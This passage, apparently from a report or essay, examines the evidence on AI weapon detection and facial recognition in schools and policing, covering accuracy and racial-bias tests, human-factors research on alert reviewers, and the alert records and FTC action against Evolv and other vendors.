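Facial recognition has much better public testing than gun detection. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a continuing evaluation in which companies submit algorithms that search for one face among many. In its own summary of the latest results, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its algorithm came first in most scenarios, including a search of 12 million identities. According to Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms miss fewer than 1 per cent of people in the database when false positives are held at 0.3 per cent. Two years earlier, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's algorithm missed only 0.15 per cent at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

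Those searches use photographs such as mugshots, and matching faces in live video is harder. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's NeoFace on the walkers whose recordings the laboratory later reused for Corsight. The correct person was the top match every time when the software searched with good still photographs. With live video, a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6, it found 89 per cent of the watchlisted people who walked past and gave about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by. Part of the gap arises because the still-photograph search had no threshold and returned the closest faces.

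The same distinction matters for claims of near-perfect accuracy. Policing Insight credits the system that British police use for database searches with 99 per cent accuracy. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database and found that it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But those searches were again run without a threshold, so the software would offer candidates even if the person wasn't in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, which eliminated false positives in the test, it found the right person 91.9 per cent of the time.

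False positives were also very unevenly distributed. The table shows how often searches wrongly returned somebody, by the group of the person searched for. Both tests used about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people.

| Software and threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight, 45 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| Corsight, 50 | 0.00% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
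| Corsight, 55 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| Corsight, 63 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Cognitec, 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Cognitec, 0.9 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A higher threshold shrinks the difference by removing nearly all the false positives. Mansfield found a similar pattern with NeoFace, which produced a statistically significant excess of false positives among Black people only at thresholds below 0.6. With a watchlist of 18,000, Corsight at threshold 50 would wrongly flag about one Black woman in 375, whereas British police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. The laboratory judged the software inequitable at that setting.

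The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences there were not statistically significant. But the test produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, involving three people, two of them Black and one Asian. With so few alerts, the laboratory could hardly have detected a difference unless it was very large. False alerts were, however, rare for everyone in the test.

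The Cognitec searches take place after a crime, so the person at risk is the one whose custody photograph wrongly comes up. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a setup known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm which it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

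The meaning of a threshold score depends on the software, so a threshold tested on one product doesn't carry over to another. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police once said it would run its system at "0.6 or above" to keep false positives fair. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the test of NeoFace, while Essex used Corsight.

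### Coughs, cheers and screams

The best-known independent test of behaviour detection is ProPublica's 2019 test of software that listens through microphones for signs of aggression. The Dutch company Sound Intelligence makes the software, and more than 100 American sites, including schools and hospitals, were using it. ProPublica's *Methodology* (2019) describes how the software was tested on a microphone sold by Louroe Electronics, with students supplying the sounds.

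A student in Connecticut with a chest cold set off the message "StressedVoice detected" by coughing, according to ProPublica's story. A class cheering for pizza also triggered an alert. Yet according to the summary in *Hearing Problems*, the software missed screams in more than half of the trials. A school could not have fixed both problems by moving the threshold, because reducing false alarms would have meant missing more screams, and vice versa. The software seems to have responded to strained, rough voices, so it may react to a sick student and miss a frightened one.

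ProPublica's test is seven years old and covers one product, so it is poor evidence about what schools can buy now. Later research has also covered video. *Intelligent Image Sensing for Crime Analysis* describes RWF-2000, a collection of surveillance clips, as the largest realistic dataset for detecting violence. Researchers can use it to compare methods on the same clips, but it doesn't replace taking a product that schools use and testing it on teenagers, as ProPublica did. There seems to be no comparable public test of the fight detectors now on sale.

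### From the test site to the corridor

Testers choose the base rate in a test, so the precision they measure doesn't carry over to a school. A fight detector that catches 90 per cent of fights and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless clips has a precision of 90 per cent if half the clips show fights, but less than 1 per cent if one clip in 1,000 does.

Camera placement and crowding also affect detection. In the EUSD exercise, the school's lobby camera produced no detections as officers came through the public entrance, because it was too far from the door. NeoFace found 83 per cent of walkers under 20 and 90 per cent of older ones, and Mansfield attributes the difference partly to shorter people being hidden behind others on the busiest day. Shorter pupils could be hidden in the same way in a crowded school corridor between lessons.

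Two street tests of the same company's software can give very different results. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a test in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system found 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, while the National Physical Laboratory measured 89 per cent at the same setting. The laboratory had compared its walkers with photographs taken the same day and had asked them not to look down at their phones. Police have neither advantage when looking for a wanted person. The two tests may also have used different versions of the software. False alerts were rare in both tests, so Essex Police had better reason to expect few wrongful stops than to expect to find most of the people it was looking for.

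None of these numbers includes what staff do after an alert. The National Physical Laboratory left the operator's judgement out of its tests, so its false-alert rates don't show how many innocent people would be stopped. The Evolv exercise was more realistic because the stadium's ordinary security staff worked the entrances without a special briefing. But it lasted one evening, with evaluators present, so it can't show whether guards still search bags properly after a month of false alerts about laptops.

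## Experiments on the people who review alerts

Holding an alert for review helps only if the reviewer cancels most false alerts and lets nearly all the real ones through. Experimenters can measure both by showing people images and counting their mistakes. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with gun alerts from school cameras, so the closest evidence comes from studies of people who search X-rays, screen for cancer or compare faces.

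### When the real threat is rare

People often miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had observers look for tools among other objects. The observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

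The reviewer in the invented school faces similar odds, with about one real alert in 100. The earlier calculation assumed that this reviewer wrongly cancels 2 per cent of real alerts. If the figure were 30 per cent, acting before the review would save one life for about every 2,500 avoidable armed responses, instead of one for every 8,300. Sending an armed response to an unchecked alert would still be hard to defend, but the case against it would be much weaker.

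The low-prevalence effect doesn't come only from people giving up a search too early, when they may not have looked at the gun. Reviewing an alert is easier in that respect, because a reviewer can hardly overlook an object that the software has put a box around. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva in which people first picked the item that looked most like the target and then decided whether it was one. The effect reappeared in that second decision, which is close to what an alert reviewer does.

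Trained staff also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The hospital's specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists who later read all 100 mammograms in a session where cancer was common. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested American security officers on five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were rare in every set but the fourth. The officers did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the last one.

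Reviewers may also miss particular weapons more often than the overall rarity of weapons would suggest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who occasionally sees replica pistols might therefore still miss a rarer weapon, such as a sawn-off shotgun.

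With facial recognition, the rare event can be the false alert. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people comparing pairs of faces missed about 25 per cent of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. In the Oxford Street example, about a tenth of Corsight's alerts would be false at a threshold of 60. Officers may therefore miss a larger share of false alerts when a high threshold makes them rare.

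### When most alarms are false

Frequent false alarms can make people respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes this effect to low alarm thresholds, which cause so many false alarms that people lose trust.

*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* tested this with drivers who received warnings of an approaching emergency vehicle. Drivers whose first two warnings were true moved over more quickly at the third than drivers who had already received a false one. Two false alarms had no greater effect than one. If school staff react the same way, the first false lockdown could cause much of their loss of trust in the system.

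Other experiments conflict on how much the false-alarm rate matters. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored road-hazard warnings whether the warnings' reliability was high or low. The paper also cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance stayed similar as the false-alarm rate changed. In one of these studies, false alarms helped because drivers who had stopped relying on the system coped better when it missed a hazard.

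In a fail-closed system, most false alarms never reach teachers, pupils or police, but reviewers still see them all. Reviewers who must answer each alert can't ignore it, as a driver can, but they may start cancelling alerts after a glance, which would look like efficient work as long as no alert showed a real gun.

### When the software has already answered

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and approve a false alert because the software issued it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation: An Attentional Integration*. If inattention fully explained the bias, people should become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after seeing the machine's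 output.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) reported a different result in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland whether each of 12 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. Half of these volunteers saw one label on a given pair and the rest saw the other, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

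When two different people's faces were labelled "same", volunteers wrongly matched them 25 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when they were labelled "different". The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones about as well as before, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. An alert can therefore bias even a reviewer who examines the image carefully.

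The volunteers who saw no label are the better comparison for alert review, because systems don't send reviewers negative results such as "not a gun". These volunteers wrongly matched 19 per cent of the different-person pairs. The rise from 19 to 25 per cent is smaller and less certain, since the margins of error overlap slightly.

Professional experience does not reliably prevent face-matching errors. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of staff at the Sydney passport office. Thirty officers had ten seconds to compare a student standing at their desk with a photograph on a laptop. They rejected 6 per cent of the genuine photographs and accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent ones, even though the photographs were only days old and the researchers had few lookalikes to choose from. Officers with more years in the job did no better.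 On a standard face-matching test, the group scored 79.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for the general population.

Those tests did not involve an algorithm, but *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested people on lists of possible matches produced by commercial software. Untrained participants made mistakes on more than half of them. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than students.

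Two recent experiments measured how people and software perform together. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Americans looked at pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but they would have done better by copying it every time.

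People didn't copy the system's answer every time, but they often followed it when it was wrong. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by between 31 and 45 per cent after people saw its answer. People who had said they were guessing switched to the wrong answer in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 6.7 per cent for people who had said they were definite. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's decision also had more influence when masks made the faces harder to compare. A reviewer is likely to be just as unsure about a gun that is only a few pixels long.

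Having longer to look made little difference to the accuracy of people's final answers, which was 79.8 per cent for those who had ten seconds and 77.6 per cent for those who had two. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so nobody could go back and check. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a vendor could fix a three-second review just by asking its analysts to look at the same image for longer.

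Mueller and colleagues used a real system that answered all 160 of their pairs correctly, and told participants that it was over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests. Every participant scored lower than the system, so each must have overruled some of its correct answers. Showing the system's similarity score instead of its verdict did not make participants more accurate, but when they saw only the verdict, they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

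These results don't show that schools should remove the reviewer. The face-matching systems were right on more than nine pairs out of ten, whereas the gun software in the invented school is wrong on about 99 alerts out of 100, so even a mediocre reviewer would improve on it. The experiments do suggest that automation bias and the low-prevalence effect won't cancel out. The same reviewer may approve an umbrella because the software flagged it and dismiss a blurred pistol because the last hundred alerts were false.

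### Race and the misidentification of weapons

The person holding an object can affect whether others see it as a weapon. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* describes a 2001 experiment by Payne in which participants saw a Black or a White face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. After a Black face, they recognised guns faster and tools more slowly, and when they had to answer quickly, they also mistook tools for guns more often.

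Later researchers used a simulated shooting task, in which a man appears holding a gun or something harmless and the participant presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, people with 630 milliseconds to answer shot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed White ones. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tended to appear in their response times instead. By contrast, *Pulling away from the trigger* found no racial difference for unarmed targets, though participants shot armed Black men more often than armed White men.

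It is less clear how far this applies to trained people. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes a study of American military cadets, who more often classified an object as a gun when a man in traditional Arabic clothing held it. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested police officers and civilians with Arab and White targets. The two groups combined were faster and made fewer mistakes when an armed target was Arab. So training doesn't reliably remove the bias, but pressing a button in a laboratory is a poor model of a street encounter, where an officer can take cover or wait.

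An alert reviewer has seconds rather than fractions of a second to decide, which should reduce errors caused by haste. But if the image is very poor, extra time may not settle the question, and the reviewer may rely on expectations instead. Bias could also cause misses, because a reviewer who is slower to see a gun in a White man's hand might cancel the alert about him. A vendor could test for such bias by giving its analysts clips that differ only in the person's race.

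### Why two reviewers make the same mistake

A second reviewer who sees the same cropped image and the same score has almost no new information. If the crop cuts off the end of an umbrella, both reviewers see a dark tube in somebody's hands. The only harmless objects they see are those that have already fooled the software. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and face-matching algorithms tend to fail on the same pairs of faces, and the same may well be true of gun detection. This helps explain how vendor analysts could forward an image of a clarinet at a school in Oviedo, Florida.

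The first reviewer's verdict can then mislead the second. Howard and colleagues found that a label had practically the same effect whether volunteers were told it came from a computer or a human, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. District staff therefore don't start from a neutral position when the vendor's analyst has marked an alert "verified".

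Howard and colleagues also cite a study by Dowsett and Burton in which people worked in pairs to compare faces. Working together helped, but the pairs did no better than their stronger member, or did worse than two people with unrelated errors should have done. The earlier figure for two independent reviewers is therefore a best case.

### The evidence for each remedy

Blind review means that the second reviewer decides before learning what the software or the first reviewer concluded. The best evidence for it comes from face-matching studies, cited by Hua and colleagues, in which a statistical combination of separate human and machine decisions was more accurate than either alone. In Hua and colleagues' own experiment, participants first answered without help, but many abandoned a correct answer after seeing the system's wrong one. A blind review should therefore record the first answer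 and count it, even if the reviewer later changes their mind.

The evidence for adding a second human is mixed. Becker and colleagues report that two people searching missed fewer rare targets in one study but not in another. In the unsuccessful study, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the two searchers worked together. Hiding the software's judgment from a reviewer is also harder with alerts than with faces, because a reviewer who receives a clip knows that something triggered it. Mixing in clips that the software never flagged would make that inference less reliable.

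Wider context means showing the whole scene, several seconds of video before and after the alert, or a second camera. It could plausibly help more than a longer look at the same crop, because later video might show a boy lifting the object to his mouth and make clear that it is a clarinet. None of these face-matching or search experiments tested wider context. It could also do harm, since a wider picture is more likely to show the person's race. One compromise would be to have the reviewer judge the object first and then open the wider view.

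There is much more evidence for seeded test alerts. Airports already use a version called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that it adds pre-recorded pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners how they did. Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary pictures contained a T, and the students found more of these Ts when 50 test pictures with feedback were added. Spreading the test pictures out worked as well as showing them in one block.

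The improvement mostly applied to targets that resembled the tests. Further experiments suggested that the tests worked by making those targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit. If a school tests its reviewers only with clear pictures of pistols, they may therefore get little better at recognising a half-hidden rifle.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

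Another remedy is to let reviewers change their answers. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults search 1,400 pictures for tools, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were slips by people who had seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Each group had only ten people, and later researchers have found the low-prevalence effect hard to eliminate, even by forcing people to wait before they answered. But a button that reopens a cancelled alert is easy to add, and 94 per cent of the corrections in this experiment were to misses.

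Employers could also choose better reviewers. Some of the Sydney passport officers made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70 per cent when guessing would have scored 50 per cent. White and colleagues therefore recommend selecting staff by aptitude. This would require a test, because Mueller and colleagues found that people have only weak insight into their own performance.

Seeding needs more care than the other remedies in a live alarm system. In the invented school, adding about ten test images of guns for every 100 false alerts would raise the share of gun images in the queue from 1 to 10 per cent. Reviewers might then assume that any convincing gun is a test, so they would have to treat every one as real until the system identified it as a test. In a fail-open system, an unanswered test alert would also go through to the police unless the software withdrew it first.

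## The alert records of weapon detection systems

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the Baltimore County school district's Omnilert gun-detection system after complaints that it was ineffective, and reported in November 2025. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police.

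These are probably the best public figures on any gun-detection system because they come from an outside body, although its investigators presumably relied on logs that the company and the district keep. If both percentages cover the same flags, 10,000 flags would produce 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four police notifications, which is under 0.04 per cent of flags.

The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and that the software searches images from 9,500 cameras. Even 2,000 forwarded alerts would imply about 50,000 flags and fewer than 20 police notifications. Fifty thousand flags is only about five per camera in two years, which is not many for software that searches video all day.

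The earlier example of a hypothetical school was more favourable to the software than Omnilert's record is. In that example, a reviewer who rejected 95 per cent of false alerts raised precision to about 16 per cent. Omnilert's monitoring filters out a similar share, but fewer than 1 per cent of the remaining alerts are serious enough for the police.

This makes it much harder to justify skipping the district's own review. In the invented school, acting on the first reviewer's word was worthwhile if the harm from a second check, *D* + 0.02*M*, was more than about five times *H*, the harm of a false intervention. If only 1 per cent of forwarded alerts are real, that harm has to be more than about 94 times *H*. If Baltimore County's reviewers stopped answering and the system failed open, the police would get more than 100 alerts for each one they hear about now.

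### The lawsuit's 99 per cent

The students suing over the armed stop at Kenwood cite the same investigation to allege that more than 99 per cent of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. But the inspector general counted alerts that didn't require a call to the police, and these include the replica weapons as well as objects that warranted a closer look.

The 99 per cent also covers only alerts that had passed Omnilert's monitoring. More than 99.96 per cent of everything the software flagged led to no police notification.

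The lawsuit's figure could underestimate how many forwarded alerts involved no real threat, because district staff can wrongly validate an alert. A few weeks after the Kenwood stop, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, where they searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff can also cancel an alert about a real gun, and that alert would then be counted as harmless. Press accounts of the investigation don't give the number of real guns, so the system's precision remains unknown.

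Some of the complaints also alleged that the software flags students of color more often than others. The inspector general concluded that it "did not show any bias" because, according to The Baltimore Banner, it looks at a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. That reason describes only the software's design. To test the complaint, someone would have to count the alerts by race and compare the counts with the racial makeup of the students on camera.

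Chad Marlow of the ACLU, quoted by StateScoop, calls weapon detection software "an abysmal failure" because of its false positives, which can lead to a dangerous police response. The Baltimore figures support his claim that false positives are common. The harm they do depends on how many get past the reviewers, and the county's record on that is much better, apart from cases like Kenwood, where a cancelled alert still reached the police.

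### What ZeroEyes counts

ZeroEyes publishes less, and its own staff compile the figures. JT Wilkins, an executive vice president, told KTNV in 2026 that the company had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients nationwide that year. More than 160, or about 4 per cent, led to "police apprehensions".

This figure doesn't show that ZeroEyes is more precise than the system in Baltimore County, where the figure was under 1 per cent, because ZeroEyes counts apprehensions and the inspector general counted police notifications. An apprehension doesn't necessarily mean an arrest, KTNV adds, and ZeroEyes hasn't explained whether it means that anyone had a gun. If its software had raised the Kenwood alert, ZeroEyes might well have counted the handcuffing of the students as an apprehension.

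"Alert" is just as vague. A member of the security team at Cornerstone Christian Academy told KTNV that ZeroEyes contacts the school even about things that are "somewhat suspicious", so some of the 4,000 alerts may never have gone to the police. The published numbers would fit if ZeroEyes called the police about all of them and 24 out of 25 calls ended without an apprehension, or if, for example, it called about only 200 and four in five led to one.

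A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the company has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". A school can't tell from that total how often there was a threat.

The count also leaves out concealed guns, which the cameras can't detect. A pupil could carry a pistol in his bag every day for a year, and the records would show neither an alert nor a miss.

Customers don't necessarily fill these gaps. Seminole County, the Florida district whose school locked down over a clarinet, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for a subscription. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the district called the system an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats.

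### Guns found in schools

Detection systems find guns. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that a system in one district identified six real firearms. Blad (2026) reports in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old on 6 March 2026 after an AI detector detected a loaded handgun in his backpack. Education Week (2023) reported that Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina had found four firearms on students while using Evolv's scanners.

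These finds matter to a school that might otherwise have had a loaded gun in a classroom, but we can't calculate precision from them without the number of alerts. Six guns in 60 alerts would be a precision of 10 per cent, and six in 60,000 would be 0.01 per cent. A district deciding whether to let alerts go straight to the police needs to know which figure is closer to the system's actual precision.

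### Hempfield's Wi-Fi detector

Before it had to rely on the alerts, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania learned that its weapon detection system raised false alarms. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that the school had deactivated the system, Wi-AI, after it repeatedly flagged binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. Wi-AI uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons. It has sensors near the entrances and can alert staff by text, email or dashboard.

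CurvePoint, the Pittsburgh company that makes Wi-AI, was looking for schools to help it develop the product. Reese (2025) wrote in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* that the company expected 15 districts nationwide to take part. Six districts in Pennsylvania agreed, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. Installation at Hempfield began in December 2025, and the school planned to introduce the system in late September 2026.

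Wi-AI could have become the school's main security system if it had reached the hoped-for accuracy of 95 per cent. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said. Even 95 per cent might not have been enough. If that figure means the system is right about 95 of every 100 pupils who walk in, a school with 1,000 pupils would still get about 50 false alerts every morning.

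CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said Hempfield had been a test site, not an "operational deployment", and blamed environmental conditions for making the system less reliable. CBS News describes the rollout as on hold, and Holtzman is open to testing the technology again. So Hempfield is better evidence about this product at this stage than about Wi-Fi detection in general. It is also a good example of how to run a trial, because the school kept its existing walk-through scanner and gets its money back.

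### The New York subway pilot

Alerts from entrance scanners usually lead straight to a search of the person or bag. The scanner is fail-open with respect to that search, which then verifies the alert before anything more serious happens. A needless search is intrusive but does far less harm than an armed stop, so a scanner can be useful with a false-alarm rate that would be intolerable in a system that sends police.

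In the summer of 2024, New York City tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns, according to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024). About 4.3 per cent of scans produced a false alarm. If each knife came from a separate alert, about 9 per cent of alerts found a knife.

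The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". The pilot didn't show that the scanners would keep guns off the subway, but the fact that they found no guns is only weak evidence against them. The police made only about 92 scans a day. If one rider in 1,000 had carried a gun and the scanners had caught every one, there would still have been about a 6 per cent chance of finding none.

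The results also leave out riders who refused a search, and anyone carrying a gun had a clear reason to refuse. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police released only four sentences, which did not cover refusals, the number of officers the scanners needed, or the length of each screening. Without the staffing figures, nobody can compare the 12 knives with what the same officers might have found by other means.

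### The Utica stabbing and alarm rates in schools

In October 2022, a student at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, with a knife that Evolv's scanners had failed to detect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later cited the stabbing in a complaint against Evolv and gave the knife's length as seven inches.

School officials responded by raising the scanners' sensitivity. That doubled the false-alarm rate to 50 per cent, according to Gizmodo's account of the FTC's filing. The district then replaced the $3.7 million system with much cheaper metal detectors.

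Htoo sued Evolv, its contractor, the school district and the city. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors* reports that his lawyers attribute the miss to two causes. They allege that Evolv deceived the district about what the scanners could do, and that school employees and city police didn't operate them properly. Evolv declined to discuss the lawsuit and described its technology as one layer of security alongside people and procedures. Both explanations could be true, but a school needs to know whether the scanner raised an alert, because training staff won't help if it didn't.

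The table shows how many people without a weapon would set off an alarm at different false-alarm rates, assuming each rate is a share of everyone scanned, as in New York. The last row comes from the title of an IPVM report, *Evolv's False Alarm Rate Ranges From 5 To 60%*.

| Setting | Source of the figure | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway, 2024 | New York police | 4.3% | 43 |
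| Utica, before the change | FTC | about 25% | 250 |
| Utica, after the change | FTC | 50% | 500 |
| Range for Evolv | IPVM | 5–60% | 50–600 |

At half a minute each, 500 searches would take more than four hours of staff time every morning.

One reason for the high rates in schools is that pupils carry a lot of metal. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the scanners detect only metallic objects, including ones that aren't weapons. Education Week reported that Vice News had obtained 2,000 internal emails from the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district, in which administrators joked about "weapons of mass instruction", meaning Chromebooks. The emails also described long queues and a warning from another district that had carried a Glock handgun through the scanners undetected.

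Charlotte-Mecklenburg schools reduced false alerts by having pupils hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through the scanner and hand umbrellas to staff beforehand. The routine is sensible, but it means the scanner no longer has to distinguish laptops from guns, and that ability was a large part of its advertised advantage over a metal detector.

False alarms can also cause misses if scanners are turned off in response, because a scanner that is off produces no alert when a weapon passes through. In April 2026, Pinellas County in Florida ended a trial of entrance scanners at two high schools after ten days. Students reported long lines and frequent alarms over laptops, scissors and metal water bottles, and said the scanners were sometimes off to keep the lines moving, according to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program*.

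The superintendent said he had stopped the trial to avoid disrupting exams. But Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* reports that the district concluded it needed to train more staff and adjust the sensitivity. The district was considering buying two units for occasional random use instead of installing scanners widely. Two units would need far fewer staff, but most pupils would enter unscreened on most days.

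### The FTC's case against Evolv

The FTC filed its complaint in November 2024, when Evolv had scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states. It alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and are faster and more accurate than metal detectors. It also challenged a claim that schools could cut labour costs by 70 per cent. Gizmodo reported that, besides the Utica stabbing, the FTC cited a case in which a scanner missed an off-duty police officer's gun while a student's lunchbox set off an alarm.

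According to the FTC, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some, produce more false alarms and might require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. With all these changes, a school's checkpoint works much like an older metal-detector checkpoint but costs more.

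Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Evolv (2024) said the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and had objected only to past marketing. The settlement does let Evolv keep selling the scanners. But several of the disputed marketing claims were about how well the scanners work, and the FTC cited weapons the scanners had missed.

A federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. Its text, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Evolv must keep records for the FTC, but the order doesn't require it to publish its alarm rates. Schools may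 therefore see more honest advertising but still lack the data to check the claims.

Some schools could also cancel their contracts. The offer covered contracts from April 2022 to June 2023 but excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Evolv offered cancellation to 65 districts, and five accepted, according to Blad.

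That is some evidence that customers were satisfied, especially since the offer left out many of those who had tested the scanners first or liked them enough to buy more. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, which drew on interviews and on surveys and emails from public records requests, also found that many customers love the product. But some districts may have stayed because replacing a scanner takes money and effort. Customers can also judge the queues and false alarms for themselves but are much less likely to notice the weapons that get through.

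### Missing data

Schools rarely learn about the weapons that scanners miss, so claims of deterrence are hard to assess. The Granite School District in Utah reported a "strong correlation" between installing Evolv's scanners and a drop in weapons on campus, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Students may have left their weapons at home, but a district knows only about the weapons it finds, so the number would also fall if the scanners missed weapons and staff searched less in other ways.

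Metal detectors have the same weakness. Blad reports that in April 2024, a Dallas student walked through metal detectors at his school's entrance and later shot a classmate in the thigh, which school police blamed on "human error". Utica's return to metal detectors saved money, but that doesn't mean the school now catches more knives.

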